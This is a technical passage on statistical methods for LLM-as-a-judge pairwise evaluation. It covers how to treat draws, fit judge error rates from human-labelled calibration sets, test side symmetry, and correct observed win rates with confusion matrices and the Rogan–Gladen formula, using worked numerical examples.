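Human raters also declare draws, and these become part of the reference verdicts. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for web search and images. For each vote, they predicted the outcome from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

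When Tang and colleagues skipped the rating updates after draws, predictions improved by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average across four rating systems, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates had no such effect. Draws therefore seem to have added more noise than information about which model was stronger.

The kind of query affected draws more than the difference between the models' ratings did. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on the queries that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Both models will probably answer a very easy question well. The rating difference had almost no effect, except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely.

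Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports evidence for the traditional reading. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, the median draw rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all these pairs, the correlation between the draw rate and the size of the lead was −0.575.

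The two results conflict, and the difference in method explains only part of the conflict. Tang and colleagues measured closeness by overall ratings, while Lee measured it by how evenly votes were split between two particular models. The draw rates also differ so much that the two papers may have counted different votes as draws, perhaps by treating "both are bad" differently. Close models may well draw more often, and easy queries may add draws whichever models are involved. In either case, the share of reference draws depends partly on the prompts, so adding easy prompts to a benchmark would increase it without any change in the systems or the judge.

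A rater may also call a draw because either verdict seems defensible. If one response is more accurate and the other is much clearer, a rater might accept "win" or "loss", depending on what the user needs, but still has to choose one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks indeterminate. It compares forced choice, where the rater selects one option, with a "response set", where the rater selects every reasonable option.

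With win, tie and loss as options, there are seven possible response sets but only three possible answers under forced choice. A rater who answers "tie" might mean that the two outputs are equally good, that either could win, or something else. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, an evaluator can recover the distribution of response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set has its own option. In their simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

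The raters and the judge may define a draw differently, which would affect the confusion matrix. They did in the Search Arena study, so some of GPT-4.1's "errors" on human draws reflect the wording of its instruction. Judges can match people well when the material leaves little room for interpretation. Zhao and colleagues made 100 pairs in which one answer was only slightly more specific than the other. At least one of two annotators called a draw on 96 of them, and the commercial judges called a draw 96% to 100% of the time under the third and fourth instructions.

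### Should the judge have a draw option?

What a draw tells us depends on how the judge would decide if it had to pick a winner. If it would do no better than chance on the pairs it calls draws, forcing a choice turns those verdicts into coin flips. For the judge in the worked example (w = 0.70, d = 0.18, l = 0.12), this gives the earlier accuracy of 0.79. The signal factor stays at 0.58, but the evaluator can no longer tell which verdicts were guesses.

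Information theory measures this loss. If A and B are equally likely to be better, an evaluator who has not seen the verdict has one bit of uncertainty. A draw from a side-symmetric judge leaves that uncertainty unchanged. If the judge names a winner, it is right with probability w/(w + l), and the remaining uncertainty is h(w/(w + l)) bits, where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The average information that a verdict carries about a pair with a true preference is therefore

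I = (w + l) × [1 − h(w/(w + l))].

For the judge in the example, the information is 0.82 × 0.40, or about 0.33 bits. Replacing draws with coin flips reduces it by about a fifth, to 1 − h(0.79), or about 0.26 bits, but doesn't change the expected net preference.

Discarding the draws, by contrast, loses no information about which response is better, because the wins and losses contain all of it. Lee discards human ties for a similar reason and calls the result a best case, because each remaining judgment then carries as much directional information as possible. The evaluator still pays for the comparisons that end in a draw.

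The same formula shows how much information a second call in the reverse order adds. A judge with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.65 in the two orders provides about 0.19 bits from a single call if the evaluator randomises the order and doesn't record it. Two independent calls, combined into one verdict, provide about 0.35 bits, but only 0.24 if their errors overlap as much as possible. The signal factor is 0.50 in all three cases, so it cannot show whether the second call was worth making.

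For the Search Arena data, the formula gives about 0.09 bits per pair for both GPT-4.1 and the nugget method. GPT-4.1 keeps more of the true lead, but the nugget method is right slightly more often when it picks a winner.

Treating forced choices as coin flips is pessimistic, because a judge may have a weak preference on the pairs it calls draws. Any accuracy above 50% on those pairs raises the signal factor. But forcing a choice also loses information by mixing weak preferences with strong ones. For the forced verdicts to carry as much information as before, the judge in the example would need to be right on about 69% of its former draws. GPT-5 exceeded that on the pairs with equal scores, so direct comparison clearly beat scoring there. An evaluator can avoid the trade-off by asking for both a forced choice and a separate statement of whether the responses are about equal.

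A judge without a real preference doesn't choose at random. In the summary study, judges that had to pick a winner tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt. This was true in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

Adding a draw option does not reliably remove the habit. The summary study compared forced choice with an "Equal" option and counted how often reversing the order changed the verdict in any way. With the option, changes were more common in six of the eight combinations, mainly because judges switched between "Equal" and a winner. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its rate of changed verdicts rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the wording of the options had altered its choices between the summaries. An evaluator who adds or removes a draw option should therefore re-estimate w, d and l rather than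 calculate them from the old rates.

The study got better results when judges assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of each summary before choosing. Adding the "Equal" option to this method gave the fewest changed verdicts in all eight combinations, but much of that consistency came from draws. The judges said "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. With the written analysis but no "Equal" option, they picked the same winner twice on 37% to 73%. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show how many of the added draws were correct.

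### Ranking models explain draws differently

Evaluators who compare many systems often fit a ranking model to the verdicts. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength π and sets the probability that A beats B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). It has no draws. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an extension that Davidson proposed in 1970:

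Pr(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

Pr(draw) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

The parameter ν sets how common draws are overall. For a given ν, draws are most likely when the two systems are equally strong. If ν = 1, equally strong systems draw a third of the time, and a system four times as strong as its opponent wins 57% of comparisons, draws 29% and loses 14%.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, uses a threshold instead. Each comparison produces a noisy difference in quality, and the result is a draw if the difference is too small to notice. With a threshold parameter θ of at least 1,

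Pr(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B),

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives the probability that B wins. The remaining probability is the chance of a draw. If θ = 2, equal systems again draw a third of the time, but a system four times as strong wins 67%, draws 22% and loses 11%.

A threshold also explains some verdicts that look contradictory. A may draw with B, and B with C, while A beats C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Such verdicts violate transitivity, the rule that the verdicts on three responses should fit a single ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites research in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of transitivity violations, so many of these violations may not be mistakes.

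The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models attribute draws to closeness in strength. The noisy channel instead lets a judge call a draw by mistake, however far apart the responses are. We cannot tell from the verdicts for one pair of systems which explanation is correct. In the worked example, the true shares were 50% wins, 10% draws and 40% losses, and the judge's expected shares were 41.8%, 22.2% and 36.0%. A Davidson model with a strength ratio of 1.16 and ν = 0.57 reproduces the judge's shares exactly without any judge errors, and so does a Rao–Kupper model with a ratio of 1.13 and θ = 1.57. Fitting Davidson's model to the true shares gives a ratio of 1.25 and ν = 0.22. Someone who fitted it to the judge's verdicts would therefore overestimate both how close the systems are in strength and how often they truly draw.

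Butler and Whelan note that counting a draw as half a win violates the statistical assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model but can work well for estimating strengths. Davidson's model also matches each system's observed points, with one point for a win and half for a draw. Judge errors shift these points towards an even split, so the estimated strengths move closer together under either method.

Verdicts on many pairs of systems help somewhat. If the reference has no draws, the two-parameter channel predicts the same draw rate d for every pair, while Davidson's model predicts fewer draws as the gap in strength grows. A draw rate that falls as the gap grows would count against the two-parameter channel, but it would not prove that the draws were correct, because the judge might make fewer mistaken draws when the gap is large. Any set of counts is also consistent with a perfect judge. To separate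 correct draws from mistaken ones, an evaluator would have to assume a curve for true draws, and the findings of Tang and colleagues give little reason to trust one based only on strength.

Using several judges doesn't solve this either. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of LLM judges, extends Bradley–Terry with a "discrimination" for each judge, which measures how strongly its verdicts follow differences in strength, and an optional threshold for ties. To decide whether to include the threshold, *AGORA* checks how well the model predicts a held-out 20% of the verdicts. The model can show that one judge has higher discrimination than another. But doubling every judge's discrimination and halving every difference in log-strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the verdicts don't determine the absolute level of error.

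Reversing the order of the responses provides some outside evidence, because if one response is better, a judge that picks a different winner after the reversal must be wrong in one of the two orders. Reference verdicts provide more, because they show directly how often the judge calls a draw when the raters preferred one response.

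## How are the error rates fitted from human-labelled comparisons?

Fitting the error rates from a calibration set is mostly counting. Deciding how far to trust the counts takes more work, because a few hundred human labels leave enough uncertainty to change the result of a comparison between two systems.

### From counts to rates

Suppose human raters labelled 500 calibration pairs, preferring one response in 400 of them and calling a draw in the other 100. On the 400 pairs with a preference, the judge picked the raters' choice 280 times, called a draw 72 times and picked the other response 48 times. On the 100 pairs the raters called draws, the judge called a draw 60 times.

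If the judge is side-symmetric and the pairs are independent, the probability of these counts is proportional to

L = w²⁸⁰ d⁷² l⁴⁸ × r⁶⁰ (1 − r)⁴⁰.

This is the multinomial likelihood, which extends the formula for repeated coin flips to more than two outcomes. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the rates that make L largest. Moving a little probability from d to w changes the logarithm of L at the rate 280/w − 72/d. At the maximum no such move can increase L, so

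280/w = 72/d = 48/l.

The rates must therefore be proportional to the counts. Since they also sum to 1, they equal the observed fractions: w = 280/400 = 0.70, d = 72/400 = 0.18 and l = 48/400 = 0.12. The same argument gives r = 60/100 = 0.60. These are the rates of the judge in the earlier worked example.

Its signal factor is 0.58. To find the standard error, score each decided pair +1 if the judge picked the better response, 0 if it called a draw and −1 if it reversed the preference. The signal factor is the average of these scores, so its standard error is

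√([w + l − (w − l)²] / n) = √(0.4836 / 400) ≈ 0.035.

A 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.65. Treating the errors in w and l as independent would give a standard error of 0.028, which is too small because a sample with unusually many correct verdicts tends to have unusually few reversals. Even a standard error of 0.035 may be too small if many of the pairs share a prompt, since such pairs carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

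Uncertainty in the estimated error rates can account for most of the variance in a result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels in one comparison. It also estimates the judge's error rates as observed fractions, but includes the sampling error of those fractions in the test. Every practical method compared in the paper did worse than an "oracle" that was given the exact error rates. The paper's variance formula explains this gap. With a threshold of 25%, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time on good and bad responses alike, and 25 failures among the 100 human-labelled responses, the estimated error rates contribute about 98% of the variance, and the 10,000 judge labels contribute the rest.

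### Testing side symmetry

Pooling the 400 decided pairs assumes that the judge is equally reliable whichever system is better. An evaluator can check this by splitting the counts:

| | A better | B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response wins | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Judge calls a draw | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| Better response loses | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

If the rates were the same on both sides, the expected counts would be 154, 39.6 and 26.4 when A is better, and 126, 32.4 and 21.6 when B is better. Pearson's chi-square statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the six cells, is about 2.3. With two degrees of freedom, a symmetric judge would produce a value at least this large about 32% of the time, so the test does not reject symmetry.

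The data don't establish symmetry either. The signal factor is 0.63 on the pairs where A was better and 0.52 on the pairs where B was. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.105 runs from about −0.03 to 0.24, so there could be no difference or a very large one. If the observed rates were the true rates, a test on 400 pairs would detect the asymmetry only about a quarter of the time. The evaluator would need about 1,700 decided pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

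An asymmetry of this size would matter. In the earlier worked example, it would raise A's reported lead from 5.8 points to about 10.5.

To support symmetry, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable, then check that the whole interval lies within that range. If the limit is 0.05 in either direction, this takes about 3,000 decided pairs even when the estimated difference is zero.

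The draws need a separate check, because side symmetry also requires the judge to pick A and B equally often when it wrongly declares a winner in a true draw. There are only 40 such errors here, so a split of 26 for A and 14 for B would still pass a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level. If 10% of comparisons are true draws, that split would add about 1.2 percentage points to A's lead.

Real judges can be far from symmetric. Gao and colleagues used three datasets of stories and summaries to measure how accurate judges were when one system was better and when the other was. GPT-3.5's two accuracies differed by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the judge instruction. Gemini 1.0 Pro's differed by 25 to 37 points, and with one instruction it was right 80% of the time when one system was better and 43% when the other was. Position bias is an unlikely cause, because they gave the judge each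 pair in both orders. Gao and colleagues suggest that when one system is much stronger, its wins are easy to recognise and its losses are hard to recognise. If so, symmetry is most plausible for two systems of similar strength.

### Deriu and colleagues' Bayesian fit

The maximum-likelihood fit gives one best value for each rate. Deriu and colleagues instead calculate a probability distribution over all plausible error rates and true shares, using human-labelled pairs and a larger set with only automatic verdicts. They do not assume side symmetry, so they estimate all six free parameters of the confusion matrix.

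The fit starts by giving each column of the matrix a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Before any data, every set of shares is equally likely. Once there are data, the parameters are the counts plus one, so the example gives Dirichlet(161, 39, 23) for the pairs where A was better. The update is this simple because the likelihood, w¹⁶⁰ d³⁸ l²², has the form of a Dirichlet density.

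The true shares of wins, draws and losses for A also get a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the human verdict counts plus one. The example has 220 wins, 100 draws and 180 losses, which gives Dirichlet(221, 101, 181). This is only valid if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparisons of interest. If the evaluator had deliberately collected extra draws, the share of draws in the sample would be too high, and all three parameters should be set to 1 instead.

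The remaining data are the judge's verdicts on pairs without human labels. For a given matrix μ and given true shares p, the judge's expected shares are μp, so its counts m of wins, draws and losses follow a multinomial distribution with those probabilities. Multiplying the three parts gives the joint posterior:

Pr(p, μ | m) ∝ Pr(m | μp) × Pr(p) × Pr(μ).

Deriu and colleagues warn against including the judge's verdicts on the calibration pairs in m, because those verdicts have already been used to estimate the matrix μ and would count twice. The human verdicts on the same pairs can inform both μ and the true shares p. The probability of a labelled pair is the chance of the human verdict, which depends on p, times the chance of the judge's verdict given the human verdict, which depends on μ.

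The joint posterior has no simple formula, so Deriu and colleagues sample from it with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. They run five chains in parallel, discard the first 2,000 draws of each and keep the next 10,000. Each of the 50,000 remaining draws contains a complete set of true shares and error rates. The true shares in each draw fit that draw's error rates, so uncertainty about the judge carries over to the comparison of the systems.

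The decision rule uses the percentage of samples in which A's true share of wins exceeds its share of losses. With a significance level γ of 0.05, A counts as better if that percentage is above 97.5%, and B counts as better if it is below 2.5%. Anything in between counts as no significant difference, though, as with the symmetry test, the reason may only be too little data. Deriu and colleagues use the rule to decide when to stop collecting human labels for a pair of systems.

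An evaluator who assumes symmetry can simplify the model by giving both outer columns the same rates, drawn from Dirichlet(281, 73, 49), with wins and losses swapped for B. This reduces the uncertainty in w from about 0.030 for A's column alone to 0.023.

### Sampling win rates from two accuracies

Gao and colleagues use two verdicts, so their judge has one accuracy for each side. Their first method, Bayesian Win Rate Sampling, gives each accuracy a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet, again with the counts plus one as parameters. It also gives the judge's observed win rate a Beta distribution. The method then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the true win rate they imply, and repeats this 10,000 times for each judge. It pools the results from all judges and reports the mean or the mode.

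Unlike in Deriu and colleagues' fit, the judge's verdicts on unlabelled pairs never affect the estimated error rates, so some sampled error rates can be incompatible with the observed win rate. A judge with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.43, such as Gemini 1.0 Pro with its least symmetric instruction, should report a win rate between 57% and 80% for the first system, whatever the true win rate. An observed win rate of 50% would imply a negative true win rate. Gao and colleagues note that their methods can become unstable in such cases.

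The second method is a Bayesian version of the 1979 Dawid–Skene model, which combines ratings from several imperfect annotators. It treats the human preference on each unlabelled pair as a hidden variable and estimates it together with the judges' accuracies. It can run without human labels, but it then depends on assumptions about the judges.

Gao and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets and measured how far the estimated win rate was from the human one. When the human-labelled pairs came from the same two systems being compared, labelling about 30% of the pairs was generally enough for either method to beat the judge's raw win rate, except for the sampling method on OpenMEVA-MANS, a set of machine-written stories. This percentage is hard to apply to other datasets because the precision of the fit depends on the number of labelled pairs, not their share.

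The results were mixed when the labels came from a different pair of systems, chosen for its similar observed win rate. This table gives the average error in percentage points, using the mode:

| Dataset | Raw win rate | Win rate sampling | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 11.2 | 11.0 |

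Both methods helped on SummEval, where the raw win rate was furthest off. On the other two datasets, the sampling method made the estimate worse. With labels from the same two systems, the mode was consistently more accurate than the mean, probably because the formula divides by the sum of the two accuracies minus one. When that number is close to zero, a few sampled values become extreme and shift the mean.

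### Limiting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a single model's responses fail. It fits the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting the error rates to a plausible range. The same mathematics applies to a pairwise win rate if "failure" is replaced by "A wins".

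As before, θ is A's true win rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's accuracies when A is better and when B is better. On labelled pairs, n₁₁ counts those on which both the humans and the judge chose A, n₁₀ those on which only the humans did, n₀₁ those on which only the judge did, and n₀₀ those on which neither did. On unlabelled pairs, the judge chose A m₁ times and B m₀ times. The log-likelihood is

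n₁₁ log(θq₁) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − q₁)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − q₀)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)q₀) + m₁ log k + m₀ log(1 − k),

where k = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) is the judge's expected win rate for A.

Because of the last two terms, the best-fitting error rates are no longer simply the fractions of calibration pairs that the judge got wrong. Suppose the humans chose A on 50 of 100 labelled pairs and B on the other 50, and the judge was right 45 times on each side, so both accuracies are 0.90 on the labelled pairs. If the judge chooses A on 54% of 10,000 unlabelled pairs, the fit has to reconcile this with the 50% of labelled pairs on which it chose A, and the maximum moves to θ = 0.53, q₁ = 0.913 and q₀ = 0.885. Chen and colleagues had already proposed this unconstrained version.

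Shen and colleagues limit each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled pairs, and search for the maximum within those limits. In the example, the limits for both q₁ and q₀ would be about 0.83 and 0.93. The unconstrained estimates already lie inside, so the limits change nothing. They matter only when the unlabelled verdicts would otherwise move an estimate outside its interval.

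The theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at exact values. Correct values make the estimated win rate more precise, but wrong values cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. Fixing the rates can therefore help when there are few labels and hurt when there are many. Mistakes in the two error rates matter equally when θ is near one half, but when one outcome is rare, mistakes in the error rate for the common outcome matter more.

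Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic-comment classification and on the safety of generated text. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no limits. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 23% on the first task and more than 30% on the second. The larger gains suggest that the judge's reliability varied with its confidence, which a single pair of error rates cannot capture.

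A simulation in the same paper shows how well the constrained fit recovers known error rates. The judge was right 90% of the time on each class, half of the responses were failures, and there were 10,000 judge-only labels. The second column gives the standard deviation of the estimated true-positive rate, and the third gives what counting alone would produce with the labels split evenly:

| Human labels | Constrained fit | Counting alone |
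|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

The joint fit is somewhat more precise, but the limits seem to have contributed little to that precision. The mean squared error of the failure rate was 0.0034, 0.0018 and 0.0010 for the three label counts. The paper's large-sample formula for the unconstrained method gives almost the same values of 0.0036, 0.0018 and 0.0009.

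Shen and colleagues' method handles only two verdicts, and they leave extending it to a full confusion matrix to future work. Deriu and colleagues' fit is the more direct choice for a judge that can also declare a draw.

### Sparse cells

Even a large calibration set can leave some of the error rates poorly estimated. Deriu and colleagues had 50 human ratings for each pair of chatbots, spread over the nine cells of the matrix. If the raters called a draw in 10 of those 50 ratings, all three rates in the middle column would be estimated from just those 10.

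The most obvious problem is a count of zero. If the judge makes no reversals on 60 decided pairs, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reversal rate l is zero, but a true rate of nearly 5% would still produce no reversals about one time in twenty. Adding one to each of the three verdict counts gives l = 1/63, or about 1.6%. For judges with two possible verdicts, Lee and colleagues similarly add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class when they calculate confidence intervals.

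These additions matter only in small samples. Adding one to each of three cells multiplies the estimated signal factor by n/(n + 3). With 400 decided pairs, this lowers an estimate of 0.58 to 0.576. With 20, it lowers the estimate by 13%. The added counts also affect draws. If an older metric never calls a draw and the middle column contains 10 pairs, the estimated r is 1/13, or about 8%, although the metric's real rate is close to zero.

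Shen and colleagues' simulations show that the estimate can be much less accurate when one class is rare. With 100 human labels and a judge that was right 99% of the time, the estimate's typical error was about 1.3 percentage points when the true failure rate was 50% and almost 8 points when it was 1%. At the 1% rate, more than a third of random samples of 100 would contain no failures and so provide no information about how the judge treats them. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* also stresses that both classes need enough examples.

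Pooling the two sides raises the smallest cell for decided pairs in the 500-pair example from 22 observations to 48. The side-symmetric model can therefore be the better choice for a small calibration set even if the judge is slightly asymmetric, as long as ignoring the asymmetry reduces accuracy less than estimating the extra parameters would.

### Which pairs should humans label?

The simplest design is to label a random sample of pairs. Chen and colleagues assume that whether a pair belongs to the calibration set depends on neither the human verdict nor the judge's. The matrix can be estimated under a weaker assumption, that the labelled pairs within each reference class are representative of that class. The evaluator can then label extra pairs from one class and the matrix's columns remain valid, but the human verdicts no longer estimate the true shares of wins, draws and losses.

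Choosing pairs by the judge's verdict distorts the columns. Suppose raters check every pair that the judge called a draw but only a random half of the pairs on which it named a winner. The 280, 72 and 48 verdicts on decided pairs become 140, 72 and 24. The apparent rates are w = 0.59, d = 0.31 and l = 0.10, and the signal factor falls from 0.58 to 0.49, although the judge hasn't changed. The evaluator can correct this by counting each pair in the half-sampled group twice, which requires a record of each pair's chance of reaching the raters.

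Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, because doctors are more likely to verify a diagnosis after a positive test. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, discuss it for evaluations that send a model's least confident answers to humans. They propose sampling randomly within each confidence level and weighting the results by the level's size.

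Choi and colleagues also derive the best way to divide labels between two classes. In the pairwise notation, the number of pairs where A is better and the number where B is better should be in the ratio

θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) : (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

If the systems are equally good and the judge's accuracy is 0.9 when A is better and 0.7 when B is better, about 40% of the labels should go to pairs where A is better and 60% to pairs where B is, because the lower accuracy is harder to estimate. Lee and colleagues apply this idea by starting with about 10 labels of each class, roughly estimating the two error rates, and then allocating the remaining labels. Choi and colleagues point out that nobody knows which class a pair belongs to until a human has judged it. Finding enough examples of one class may therefore require many more labels than the formula includes.

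### Noisy human labels

All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct, so mistakes by the raters distort the fitted rates.

Suppose raters pick the wrong response on 10% of pairs with a true preference, A and B are equally often better, and the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. A judge with true rates w = 0.70 and l = 0.12 would then appear to have

w = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.642

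l = 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.178.

The apparent signal factor is 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.464. More calibration pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not remove its error. An evaluator who used it to correct the judge's net preference would overstate the true lead.

Rater errors can also make a symmetric judge look asymmetric. If A is truly better on 55% of decided pairs, a rater's vote for A is more likely to be right than a vote for B. The judge's apparent signal factor is then about 0.48 on pairs where the raters chose A and 0.44 on pairs where they chose B. A rejection of symmetry may therefore be due to rater errors as well as to the judge.

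If the evaluator knows the raters' error rate, they can recover the judge's true figure in the balanced case by dividing 0.464 by 0.8, which gives 0.58. Choi and colleagues extend their framework to imperfect human labels in a similar way, but this requires human and judge errors to be independent given the truth. If the raters and the judge both tend to prefer longer responses, for example, they will often be wrong together. The judge will then look better than it is, and the adjustment will increase the overestimate.

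When the raters' error rates are unknown, the evaluator can try to estimate them along with the judge's. Zhang and colleagues jointly estimate each rater's confusion matrix and the judge's position bias. In their simulations, this worked better than fixing either one. The method also distinguished a judge built to be unbiased from one that favoured the first position, with estimated bias coefficients of 0.01 and 1.40 respectively. The simulated raters were designed to follow the model's assumptions, so these results don't show how well the method works when raters and judges tend to make the same mistakes.

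## How do the fitted rates correct a win rate, and at what cost in precision?

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can use its verdicts to estimate the true shares of wins, draws and losses. For a side-symmetric judge, correcting the net preference takes a single division, which also enlarges the random error in the result.

### Dividing by the signal factor

On average, a side-symmetric judge reports w − l times the true net preference, so

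corrected net preference = observed net preference / (w − l).

Suppose the judge from the worked example compares A and B on 2,000 new prompts and puts A ahead by 5.8 points. Dividing by the fitted signal factor of 0.58 gives a corrected lead of 0.058/0.58 = 0.10, or 10 points. If draws count as half a win, the correction raises A's score from 52.9% to 55%.

The win-tie rate also depends on the share of draws, which needs its own correction. The judge calls a draw with probability d when there is a true preference and r when there is none, so the true share of draws is

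p₀ = (observed share of draws − d) / (r − d).

The judge called 22.2% of the comparisons draws, which gives a corrected draw rate of 0.042/0.42 = 0.10. The other 90% are wins and losses that differ by 10 points, so A wins 50% and loses 40%. A's corrected win-tie rate is 60%, compared with 64.0% in the judge's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues give the general version, which doesn't need side symmetry. The observed shares are p̂ = μp, so the true shares are

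p = μ⁻¹p̂,

where μ⁻¹ is the inverse of the confusion matrix. In the example, the first row of the inverse gives A's true wins as 1.576 times the observed wins, minus 0.476 times the observed draws and 0.148 times the observed losses. The result is again 0.50.

A side-symmetric judge's matrix has no inverse if w = l or r = d. If r = d, the judge calls a draw equally often whether or not the responses are equally good, so its verdicts contain no information about the true share of draws. The net preference is still recoverable. Older text metrics are close to this case because they almost never give a draw.

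### The Rogan–Gladen formula

If the judge always picks a winner but may be more accurate when one system is better, the correction is

θ = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the formula corrects an observed win rate of 60% to 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

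The denominator is known as Youden's J. If it is zero, the judge picks A equally often whichever system is better, and no correction is possible. If it is close to zero, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the result. The table shows the corrected win rate when the true value is 50% and the evaluator's estimate of q₀ is off by 5 percentage points:

| Judge | J | q₀ too low | q₀ correct | q₀ too high |
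|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 0.90, q₀ = 0.70 | 0.60 | 45.5% | 50% | 53.8% |
| q₁ = 0.60, q₀ = 0.55 | 0.15 | 25.0% | 50% | 62.5% |

With few labels, the estimate of J can be negative when the true value is positive, and the formula then reverses the direction of the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting q₀, q₁ and J with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

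### The width of the interval

The corrected lead contains sampling error from the new comparisons and from the calibration set. Let D be the observed net preference and s the fitted signal factor. A small error in D changes D/s by 1/s times as much, and a small error in s changes it by D/s² times as much. If the two samples are independent, the variance of the corrected lead is approximately

[Var(D) + (D/s)² Var(s)] / s².

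Each new comparison contributes +1, 0 or −1 to D, so Var(D) is the share of decided verdicts minus D², divided by the number of comparisons. In the example this is (0.778 − 0.003)/2,000, which is a standard error of 0.0197. The signal factor has a standard error of 0.035 from 400 decided calibration pairs. The standard error of the corrected lead is then

√(0.0197² + 0.10² × 0.035²) / 0.58 ≈ 0.034,

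and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17.

About 97% of this variance comes from the new comparisons, whereas in Feng and colleagues' test of a failure rate, about 98% came from the estimated error rates. The difference is due to side symmetry. With it, misestimating s can only scale the lead, and 6% of a 10-point lead is only 0.6 points. Without it, misestimating the error rates can also add a constant to the result.

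The uncorrected interval runs from about 2 to 10 points and just excludes the true lead. With more comparisons, it would narrow around the wrong value, 5.8 points.

The correction doesn't change the evidence about which system is ahead. The observed lead is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and dividing both the lead and its standard error by 0.58 leaves that ratio the same. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is ahead can skip the correction, provided the judge is side-symmetric and w is larger than l.

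In small samples, the uncorrected lead can also be the better estimate of the lead's size. In the example, it is 4.2 points too low on average but varies less than the corrected lead, so its mean squared error is smaller when there are fewer than about 880 comparisons. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists found the same problem with the Rogan–Gladen estimate in 2003.

A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows this trade-off for the matrix correction. A simulated judge that favoured middle grades sorted 1,000 papers into six review categories, and 200 labelled items served as the calibration set. The true count for "weak accept" was 250. The judge put 312 papers there on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true count was 300, and the correction changed the average from 322 to 280, so the average error barely shrank. The reported standard errors imply that the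 corrected "weak reject" count varied by about 37 papers between runs, compared with 11 for the raw count, so the raw count would usually be closer to the truth in a single run.

### How many comparisons does a noisy judge need?

If the observed lead equals its expected value D, the number of comparisons at which a 95% interval just excludes zero is

N = 1.96² × (share of decided verdicts − D²) / D².

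In the worked example, D is 0.10 and the decided share is 0.90 for a perfect judge, which therefore needs 342 comparisons. For the noisy judge, D is 0.058 and the decided share is 0.778, so it needs 885 comparisons, about 2.6 times as many.

With these numbers, the evaluator would have about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the observed lead falls below its expected value half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 700 comparisons with the perfect judge and 1,800 with the noisy one.

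The judge's draws reduce the number of comparisons needed. Replacing them with coin flips would leave D at 0.058 but raise the decided share to 1, which would increase the number needed from 885 to about 1,140.

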